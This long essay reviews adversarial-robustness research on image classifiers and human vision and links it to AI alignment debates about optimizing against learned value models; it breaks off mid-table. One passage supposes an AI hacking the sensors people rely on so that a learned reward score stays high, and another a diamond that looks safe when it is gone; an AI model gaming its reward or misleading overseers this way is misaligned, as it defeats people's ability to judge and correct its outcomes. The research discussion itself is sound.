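In 2018, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed whether training could ever remove flaws like adversarial examples. Yudkowsky thought that no amount of computing power people could realistically obtain would remove the "weird squiggles". He also doubted that a competitive training method without findable squiggles would exist by the time somebody was trying to build general AI with machine learning.

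Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work at a large enough scale, and suspected that the networks were too small. Labelling every slightly altered photograph correctly is harder than labelling most of them correctly, so it takes a larger network, which in turn needs more data.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on natural data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

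min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a photograph, y for its correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is an attack on one photograph. The outer part selects the weights that do best when every photograph has its worst allowed change. If the worst-case loss on a photograph is low enough, no change in S can fool the network on it.

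Calculating the inner maximum exactly is too hard, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel value that has left the allowed range back to the edge of it. On CIFAR-10, each round of training went as follows:

1. Take a batch of photographs and move each to a random point within the limit, which was 8/255 per pixel value.
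2. Take seven steps of 2/255 that raise the loss, applying Π after each.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
4. Attack the next batch using the new weights.

The last step matters because the network's weak points change as it learns. A stored collection of attacks goes out of date, which is one reason retraining on fooling images worked so poorly.

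The guarantee depends on how well the search finds the maximum. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. A much worse change could still exist, but a gradient search would be unlikely to find it. When the limit was large, a network trained on one-step attacks learned to handle those attacks but still failed against attacks with more steps.

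The earlier example with 10,000 weak features shows how this training changes what a classifier learns. The attacker can reverse each weak feature or shift it the other way, so any nonzero weight on one raises the worst-case loss. The classifier therefore does best by ignoring the weak features and relying on the robust one. Its accuracy on natural data falls from 99.95% to 95%, but stays at 95% under attack.

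How well training against attacks worked depended on the network's size, much as Christiano would later suggest. When Mądry and colleagues trained a small digit network against strong attacks, it gave every digit the same label, even though it could learn to classify digits under ordinary training. Larger networks reached lower worst-case losses. The best digit network was right 89.3% of the time under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a network ten times as wide as the standard one was right 45.8% of the time under the strongest attack.

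### Recognizable images from a robust classifier

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that, unlike attacks on ordinary networks, attacks on adversarially trained ones have to add things people can see, such as features of the other class, to change the label. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used this to generate pictures with only a classifier.

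Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to resist changes of size 3, which is about two brightness steps per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. To make a picture of a class, they drew a rough starting image from a bell curve fitted to that class's photographs. They then took 60 gradient steps to raise the network's confidence in the class, keeping the picture within a distance of 40 from the starting image. A distance of 40 is about 26 brightness steps per value, or 13 times the size of the changes in training.

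The results were recognizable objects, even though the network labelled only 45% of ordinary photographs correctly. In 2014, a similar search against AlexNet had mostly produced unrecognizable images. This is direct evidence that a search for high scores can end where the model and people agree, even well beyond the distance covered in training. But it helped that the starting images already had the typical colors and rough layout of the class, and that the limit of 40 restricted how far the search could go.

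These pictures even scored higher than those from BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality (259 to 233). They did far worse on a second measure, which compares generated pictures with real ones. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the Inception Score depends on another network's confidence, and that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to transfer between networks.

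Adversarial training removes cues that a small change can reverse, but the cues that remain can still be wrong. When the same researchers trained a robust network to tell horses from zebras, with a limit on how much each pixel could change, it seemed to associate horses with blue sky. Editing images of zebras to raise the network's "horse" score then failed to turn them into horses. Small changes to the pixels can't remove a sky, so this kind of training didn't discourage the network from using it.

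### Robust accuracy since 2017

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly when an attack can change them within a fixed limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its figures are upper bounds because a better attack could lower them.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model withstood attack on 75.28% of the test images, slightly more than the 73.71% that *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) reported. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper et al., 2026) gives figures for four leading robust models on a sample of 1,000 photographs. The best was Swin-L, a vision transformer.

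| Network | Dataset | Limit per pixel value | Ordinary photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Most robust model in Bunzel's survey | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Swin-L, from Reznik and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

*Accuracy of adversarially trained networks. The 2017 figure comes from a weaker attack than the others, so the improvement since then is somewhat larger than it looks.*

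This is substantial progress, but an attacker can still fool the best network on a quarter of the images, which are very small and have ten possible labels. Progress also seems to have slowed. All 98 models in the survey's main CIFAR-10 group date from 2018 to 2024.

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on ordinary photographs. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Yudkowsky's prediction was about a competitive method, and for most uses a developer would have little reason to accept such a loss of accuracy.

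Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how much more size and data would help. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures each. Then they fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. Increasing either one shrinks its own term, with diminishing returns, but E remains no matter how large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated pictures. Even with perfect pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

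Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The best network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues used a little over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, so it could easily be wrong, and it assumes that the training method stays the same. Better methods help. By balancing network size and data more carefully, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with the same amount of computation and a network less than a third as large.

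The 90% ceiling is partly a fault of the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best network, and judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. If people labeled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, almost exactly where the formula levels off.

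Some of the network's remaining "errors" are not divergence from people, because the attack also changed what people see. Even with these invalid pictures removed, the network scored 79.5% and people an estimated 96.5%. Only a few people rated the pictures, and they worked on the project, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Invalid pictures also cause problems in training. Adversarial training keeps the original label after every attack, so if an attack turns a horse into something else, the network learns to keep labeling it a horse. Tramèr and colleagues found this excessive invariance in digit classifiers and expected to see it on photographs once models became robust enough. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that training attacks do produce invalid pictures.

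### A defense that misdirected the search

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defense that needs no adversarial training. The network receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise added, so a misleading pattern has to work at several scales at once. Separate classifiers predict the label from several of the network's layers. For each label, a rule called CrossMax rescales the classifiers' scores and keeps the third-highest, so one or two fooled layers can't decide the outcome.

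Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on the harder CIFAR-100. In what looked like a more demanding test, a search that started from a blank image and raised the network's "cat" score, with no limit on how far the image could change, produced cat-like features.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the released code and attacked it more carefully. The noise and the CrossMax rule had made the gradients nearly useless for finding small harmful changes, so the researchers replaced CrossMax with a plain average. They attacked that version, averaging each gradient over many random draws of the noise, and then gave the resulting pictures to the original network.

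| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Best combination of attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

*Accuracy on 100 test pictures from each dataset, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Most of the apparent robustness had come from a search that went in the wrong direction. Fort discovered that a bug in an earlier version of this evaluation had allowed changes up to ten times too large.

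The result also weakens the evidence from recognizable images. When a search could change an image freely, it produced features that looked cat-like to people, yet small changes still fooled the same network on most pictures. If a grader's highest-scoring inputs looked sensible to people, that alone would not show that the grader was safe to optimize against.

### Outside the training limit

The guarantee from adversarial training covers only the changes in the set S. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues held up well against changes up to the training limit of 0.3 per pixel value, then lost accuracy sharply just past it. Some loss is unavoidable as the limit grows, because an attacker who can move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform gray. But the drop came well before that point. The same network did fairly well against attacks with a limit on total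 change, which it had not trained on, so some robustness carries over to other kinds of attack.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, searched much further out. They started from random noise and changed it until a network gave a chosen label more than 90% confidence. Robust networks give only 60% to 70% to the CIFAR-10 test pictures that they label correctly, so these images got higher confidence than real photographs usually do. The researchers then measured how many independent ways the images for one label vary:

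d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 10. Photographs from one CIFAR-10 class have a d of about 10. The value was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network's images, and about 250 for those of the most robust networks.

Across 18 networks, greater robustness was correlated with a lower d, but nearly all the images still looked like noise. For one network with 71% robust accuracy, however, the search produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, and those labels had the lowest d.

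Salvatore and colleagues take d as a sign of how much of the space of images a network assigns to each label, but d also depends on where the search began. An ordinary network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so the final images are still almost the starting noise, which varies in every direction, and d is high. With a robust network, the search has to travel further. The squared distance from the starting noise rose from near 0 for the largest values of d to about 600 for the smallest, compared with about 512 between two random noise images. Under either reading of d, robust networks still confidently label many images that mean nothing to people. Santurkar and colleagues got much better pictures using class-like starting images and a different dataset, so the starting point probably matters a lot.

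Reznik and colleagues restricted their search to images that people could classify. They generated the images with BigGAN and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust its inputs until two robust ImageNet classifiers assigned high confidence to different classes. They made 1,008 such images using pairs drawn from four classifiers, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes.

People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of the other viewers predicted a viewer's answer 85% to 87% of the time, while each classifier's answers matched only 49% to 51%. The design forces an average near 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always disagree and only one can match a given viewer. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. Seventeen other robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison.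 They matched viewers 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between viewers. The pictures come from a search for disagreement, so these figures don't show how common such pictures are.

### Correct labels for states of the world

Zack M. Davis interprets the image results hopefully in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. If squiggles arise because networks rely on fragile patterns that predict the labels, and not as an inevitable by-product of gradient descent, then training that penalizes fragile patterns may remove the squiggles. Adversarial training does this to some extent, and people can often see the changes that still fool a robust network.

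A commenter on Davis's essay objects that adversarial training needs a list of allowed changes and a correct label for each result. For photographs, both come from assuming that a picture of a cat still shows a cat if no pixel value changes by more than 8/255. A single labelled photograph then yields an enormous number of labelled variations. The invalid pictures show that even this assumption sometimes fails.

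No comparable rule exists for states of the world. Changing one digit in a prescription can kill a patient, while rewriting a whole report may make no difference to anyone. So keeping a change small does little to ensure that the outcome stays as good. The states a powerful optimizer would reach might also be very unlike any that people have judged, and people can judge them wrongly. In Wentworth's example of killings that go unreported, people would label the bad world as good, and adversarial training would then make the AI's concept reliably wrong.

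Christiano's 2018 comments suggest a partial solution, which is to train the system on whatever strange inputs it actually generates and repeat this as those inputs change. Developers then needn't list the inputs in advance, but someone must still label them correctly, and no early mistake can be irreversible. Christiano therefore hoped that a system could learn to stay well clear of irreversible harm, and that this would be easier than matching human values exactly. Another participant doubted that this is a separate, easier task, because an AI with a big job makes many small decisions, and if its model of the world is wrong, many of them can go wrong together. Adversarial training of reward models is an easier case, because people can usually judge an answer by reading it.

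So far the evidence favors Yudkowsky. Eight years after the exchange, no training method has matched the accuracy of ordinary training without leaving errors that a simple gradient search can find, even on CIFAR-10. Christiano was right that larger networks and more data help, and no one has yet shown that enough of both would fail. The two predictions are compatible, because Christiano's was about what would happen with enough capacity and data, while Yudkowsky's was about the amounts people could obtain. If the estimate of 10³⁰ operations is anywhere near correct, both could turn out to be right unless the methods improve a great deal.

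## Images that mislead people as well

All the tests so far have counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with people. If a search can also find pictures that people misjudge, a model that matched people exactly would misjudge those pictures too.

People are harder to attack than networks because nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. Researchers instead search against networks, then check whether the resulting images also change people's answers. Searching against a substitute can miss many weaknesses specific to the target. Reznik and colleagues tested four robust classifiers, and each matched people about half the time on images from searches against that classifier, but 65% to 72% of the time on images from searches against the other three. If people also have weaknesses that networks don't share, these experiments would understate them.

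### A cat shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten networks would confuse cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, or broccoli with cabbage. They first blurred the networks' input towards the edges, much as the eye does. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps. People could notice the changes, but those with unlimited time generally still saw the original object.

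The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short visual processing, and then chose between the two labels. As a control, the researchers turned the adversarial change upside down before adding it, which distorts the picture just as much but has almost no effect on networks. Most participants did worse with the upright change than with the control: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what appear to be the same data and estimates that the upright change added 4 to 9 percentage points to the error rate.

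Sometimes participants had to choose between two wrong labels. They might see an airplane, altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the image harder to recognize.

Some of the extra errors may still have come from changes that hid useful details. When 50 other people sorted the cats and dogs without a time limit, they got 13.5% wrong with the upright change and 8.9% with the control.

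### Two pictures and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, with about 390 people in each experiment. In one, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelet, for as long as they liked. The researchers had used a search to alter one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, a truck.

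With changes of two brightness steps, people gave the answer the search had targeted 52% of the time, where chance was 50%. A network not used in the search did so 85.3% of the time. Following the change in 4% of trials and guessing in the rest would produce the human score, while the network's score would require following it in about 71%. The human effect grew with larger changes but averaged only 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all four sizes.

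The effect is real but tiny, and it shows up only because both pictures had the same main content. When people had to name what was in a picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps. They seem to register some of the same faint patterns as networks but give them far less weight.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Both of these studies mainly used ordinary networks to find the changes. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) started from an adversarially trained network and adapted it to a monkey's brain. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognizes objects. Each day they used the network to compute image changes that should alter the activity at each site, showed the monkey the pictures for 100 milliseconds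 each, and retrained the network on the responses.

Between the second and the sixth day, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold because the search was using a better model of the neurons. Even the last measurements are therefore lower limits on the neurons' sensitivity. Relative to each unit's normal variation in activity between photographs, the brain sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. People asked to detect the smallest changes were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

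Somewhat larger changes could turn a picture from a category that barely activated a site into a "super-stimulus". These pictures drove the sites to an average of 310 impulses per second, compared with 216 for the categories the sites normally responded to most. As with the 2014 fooling images, the search found inputs that scored higher than natural examples but usually didn't look like them.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argue that the brain spreads information about an object over many neurons, so an attack on one of them need not change what the animal sees. They assume that the monkey still recognized the pictures, which the experiment did not test. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the method from single sites to chosen patterns of activity across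 a population of neurons. That weakens the objection, but only a behavioral test can show whether perception changes too.

### What robust networks find

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 participants photographs of animals for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine categories. Changes to the photographs had a size of up to 30, which is about 20 brightness steps per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of up to 30 leave people's answers mostly unchanged.

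When image changes of size 30 were computed against a robust ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size had almost no effect when computed against an ordinary ResNet-50, and blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal didn't work either. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Disrupting people's answers took changes about twice as large as those needed to disrupt a second robust network to the same degree.

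It is less clear whether these pictures mislead anyone. If a search draws enough of a bird into a photograph of a dog, "bird" may be a reasonable answer. Guo and colleagues call it trivial to alter people's answers with a change of more than 20, because that is enough to paste in another object. In the 2018 experiment, people's unhurried judgment could show that their quick answers were wrong. Gaziv and colleagues report no comparable check with unlimited viewing time.

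Smaller changes raise the same question, as Bartoldson and colleagues had already shown with the invalid pictures they found. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports more such cases from attacks on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution defense, including an altered picture of a house that both the model and most people called a road.

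### Can people guess the machine's label?

Fooling images have no original object for people to recognize, and Nguyen and colleagues described some of their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people fooling images, along with altered digits, photographs and 3D objects, and in most experiments asked them to guess what a machine had called each one. In every experiment, a large majority of participants did better than chance.

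Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure is a poor indicator of how often people and machines agree. With 48 labels and 48 images, participants counted as above chance if they matched the machine at least twice, as did half of those who matched it once. About 45% of participants guessing at random would therefore have counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead.

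| Images | Labels or images to choose from | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images, machine's second choice as the alternative | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterned fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterned fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
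| Static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

*Two measures of agreement in the same experiments, from Zhou and Firestone and the reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues.*

The new experiments by Dujmović and colleagues suggest that people were mostly making educated guesses from color and shape. The network labeled one image, which showed a glowing orange curve, "volcano". People chose the network's label for such images 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but 28.5% of the time when the alternatives also fitted what was visible, such as "lighter" and "table lamp". The second figure is barely above the 25% expected by chance. The network had picked its label from 1,000 with more than 99% confidence. For newly made static, people chose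 the network's label at chance level, and they did no better than chance on any single image. Images that fooled at least nine of ten networks were no easier for people, who fell below chance when the alternatives were plausible.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In the peer review published with Dujmović and colleagues' paper, Firestone writes that the reanalysis still supports the modest claim that the images are not "totally unrecognizable". Firestone also quotes Nguyen as conceding that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

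Whether people would accept the machine's label matters more for concept divergence than whether they can guess it. Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog, but nobody takes it for one. A standard classifier has to assign a label, so its output can't show this difference.

### How far robust training narrows the gap

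These results could mean that human and machine concepts differ in degree, and that robust training brings them closer. The experiments with people support this for fairly small changes to photographs. Alterations computed against a robust network changed people's answers, while those computed against an ordinary network hardly did.

The images that Reznik and colleagues designed to make robust classifiers disagree are strong evidence that this closeness has limits. Even when all ten viewers of an image agreed, the classifiers targeted by the search matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. In a simulation where people's answers followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier matched them at least 85% of the time, so the test didn't force low agreement on every classifier.

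Among the 17 robust networks not used to make the images, the more robust ones showed no reliable sign of being closer to people. Two of these networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as a network agreed with a person, so the networks don't seem to share a single concept that differs from the human one.

These findings are compatible because the two groups searched for different things. Gaziv and colleagues looked for changes that a robust network scored as making a dog more like a bird, and people often agreed. Reznik and colleagues looked for images that robust networks classify differently, and those images didn't have to stay close to a photograph. A powerful optimizer could also end up far from natural inputs, so it is more like the second search.

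### Do human values have false maxima?

The other reading is that human values may be open to the same kind of attack as learned models, as Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has argued. On this view, people probably judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations and judge badly outside it. Their values could then have false maxima, outcomes they would rate very highly but reject if they understood them better. An AI that copied human judgment perfectly would copy the false maxima too. Dai suggests cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases where people have already exploited such weaknesses in others. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's list of AI risks that need clearer explanation, includes the wider problem as "human-AI safety".

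An AI safety researcher replied that people's intuitions about value would probably fail badly in unfamiliar surroundings, but that people can also reason explicitly and notice when something is wrong. Such reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other but expected the check to fail under heavier search pressure. Some arguments are persuasive but wrong, and motivated reasoning can push intuition and deliberation towards the same mistake.

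Another researcher accepted that people behave badly on some inputs but doubted that the comparison with machine learning adds much, because the details of the problem and the possible remedies are quite different.

The image experiments give the first reply some support, since people with enough time corrected most of the errors they made at 63 milliseconds. But the attacks were weak, because researchers had to compute them on neural networks. Vision is also an easy case, because a longer look usually settles whether a picture shows a cat, while longer thought about what is good can leave people disagreeing or more confident in a mistake. None of these experiments tested values. A first step would be to test whether a subtle change could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, a question Veerabadran and colleagues leave open.

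Even a good second check only increases the amount of search needed to find a bad plan that passes. Suppose a person wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000 on quick judgment and one in 1,000 on careful judgment, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. One bad plan in a million would then pass both checks. A search through 10 million bad plans would still find ten of these on average, and more if the mistakes tend to coincide.

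Developers could aim an AI at the judgments people would reach in a safe environment with plenty of time to think, instead of the ones they make now. This would help only if reflection corrects more errors than it adds. It would also make training harder, because developers can collect people's present judgments but can only estimate what they would conclude after long reflection.

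## Generating a face versus maximizing a face score

In the cases so far, the trouble came from searching for the input that a model or a person scores highest. Image generators instead learn from photographs of faces and then produce convincing pictures of people who don't exist, although nobody gave them a definition of a face. In 2022, several AI safety researchers argued about whether this success is good news for learning human values.

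### Faces with noses

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out a single component, a powerful optimizer that follows the description may produce a future worth almost nothing. If the description leaves out boredom, for example, the optimizer might repeat one perfect moment forever.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that this shows only that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong. But programs that learn faces from photographs don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated faces were blatantly misshapen, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from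 memory might leave out the nose, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors. People's own values also differ, so if an AI's errors were no larger than those differences, giving it control of the future might be no worse than giving control to another person.

Some readers objected that people had only doubted whether a capable AI would care about human values, not whether it would learn them. But in 2008 Yudkowsky had described the problem as one of communication, which meant "transmitting category boundaries", such as "good", that no training data could fully settle. Grace's faces are evidence against a strong form of that view, since models have learned complicated categories from examples better than many people expected at the time.

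Nate Soares replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". An optimizer with a learned concept of a good outcome would look for the best outcome it could reach, and might not stop at a typical good one. On this view, the test of a face concept is whether the picture it scores highest looks human.

### Which errors are small?

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) pointed out in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that whether small errors in learned values are safe depends on what "small" means. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and U′(s) the learned estimate, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. An optimizer that maximizes U′ then loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best outcome. The outcome it picks is worth at least its estimate minus ε, and that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best outcome, which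 is at most ε too low. If ε is small, the loss is also small, so Grace is right that small errors of this kind are safe.

Training gives no such guarantee, because it controls only the average error on natural data. A maximizer can pick out a large error that hardly affects the average, as with the rare non-birds that scored 1.0. Jenner and Treutlein expect errors of this kind. A score learned from human ratings might be about right in ordinary situations and still be very high when an AI has hacked the sensors that people rely on. Adversarial examples show that learned models can have a low average error and still make large errors on inputs very close to natural ones.

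Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed the same question in a recorded conversation. Fernandez would trust the face generator to draw a face even if the world depended on it. Erdil replied that people had already tested it on drawing faces, and would not connect its model of faces to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. Erdil guessed that one or two in a million of its pictures look very unrealistic. Those pictures do no harm, since somebody can notice a bad one and correct the model, but developers can't wait for a mistake and then retrain when a single mistake can be catastrophic.

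The two agreed that faces differ from values in another way: people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly by looking at it, but they can't judge every plan that way. For example, a diamond may look safe in its room when it is gone. Fernandez concluded that Grace's analogy moves the difficulty from the complexity of human values to the problem of judging outcomes. Erdil agreed that complexity is not a problem in itself, since machine learning handles complicated functions all the time, but thought that fragility still matters because a powerful optimizer can push a small mistake very far before anyone can fix it.

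### Sampling and maximizing

"Maximally facelike" can mean two things, and one critic of Soares took it to mean the generator's most probable output. The website used a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The most probable list is all zeros, and the critic reported that it produces a normal face.

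Others answered that Soares meant the picture with the highest score from a discriminator or classifier. One of them argued that an AI whose task is to write an excellent essay needs the essay that scores highest for quality, because the most probable essay is useless and might be a single word.

Bayes' rule shows how the two are related:

p(x | face) = p(face | x) · p(x) / p(face)

A face generator samples pictures x from p(x | face), which is proportional to p(face | x) p(x). A maximizer searches for the x with the highest p(face | x), regardless of p(x), which is how common such a picture is.

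Suppose one natural picture in 100 is a face, and a classifier gives each face a confidence of 0.9. One picture in a billion is a strange pattern that gets 1.0, and everything else gets 0. A perfect sampler would produce the pattern about once in 9 million tries, while a maximizer would produce it every time. Both use the same classifier, so a generator can make excellent faces even if the picture the classifier scores highest isn't a face.

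Several participants predicted that a search for the discriminator's highest-scoring face would produce something horrifying, though none of them reported trying it. Similar experiments on classifiers have had mixed results. Searches against AlexNet mostly produced unrecognizable images. In 2019, three years before Soares set the test, Santurkar and colleagues got recognizable objects from an adversarially trained classifier, though they used class-like starting images and a limited search. Soares was therefore right that realistic samples don't show what maximizing the score would produce, but the result isn't always horrifying.

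### A dial between the two

Most image generators now use diffusion. In training, a program adds noise to photographs in many small steps, and a network learns to undo them. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step it predicts the average μ and spread Σ of a bell curve for the slightly cleaner picture, and the program draws the next picture at random from that curve.

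A classifier can steer this process towards a label y. It has to train on noisy pictures, because it must judge unfinished ones. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) gives the rule for each step, which is to draw the next picture from a bell curve centered on

μ + s · Σ · ∇ₓ log p(y | x)

The gradient points in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence fastest, and s, the guidance scale, sets how far to move the center in that direction. Taken over all the steps, the process roughly follows the gradient of

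log p(x) + s · log p(y | x)

with some randomness added at each step. It therefore favors pictures in proportion to p(x) · p(y | x)^s. With s = 0 the classifier has no influence. With s = 1, Bayes' rule says that the result is a fair sample of pictures with label y. As s grows, p(x) matters less and less, and in the limit only the classifier's favorite pictures remain.

In the example with the strange pattern, each face has a weight of 0.9^s and the pattern has a weight of 1.

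| Guidance scale s | Share of samples that show the pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 9 million |
| 10 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 270 |
| 153 | 1 in 2 |
| 200 | 99.3% |

As the scale rises, what the generator has learned about natural pictures keeps the pattern rare over a wide range, and then the pattern takes over quite quickly. The range is wide partly because a confidence can't exceed 1, so the pattern has only a small advantage over a face. A grader with no upper limit on its scores would offer less protection. If its score replaced log p(y | x) and the pattern scored 5 points above the faces, the pattern would make up half the samples at a scale of only about 3.2.

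A higher scale s also reduces variety by concentrating the samples near the input the classifier scores highest. Suppose natural inputs are single numbers that follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier's confidence is exp(−(x − 2)²/2), which peaks at x = 2. The guided samples then follow a bell curve centered on 2s/(1 + s), with a standard deviation of 1/√(1 + s). As s rises from 1 to 10, the center moves from 1 to 1.82 and the standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.30.

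Guidance doesn't need a separate classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a diffusion model both with and without labels and combined its two predictions. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | x) equals log p(x | y) − log p(x) up to a constant, so the difference between the two predictions can replace the classifier's gradient. This version has since become standard, according to *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025).

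Critics of Soares were right that diffusion models don't search for the most facelike picture, but in ordinary use the models don't sample faithfully from the distribution they learned either. The guidance scale is typically above 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes, and this moves them part of the way towards maximizing.

### What the dial does to pictures

The experiments in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* used two ImageNet generators, one trained with class labels and one without. Three measures compare the generated pictures with real photographs. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones. Recall is the share of real photographs that fall within the range of the generated ones, so it measures variety. FID is a distance between the two collections that reflects both realism and variety, and lower is better.

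| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | None | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
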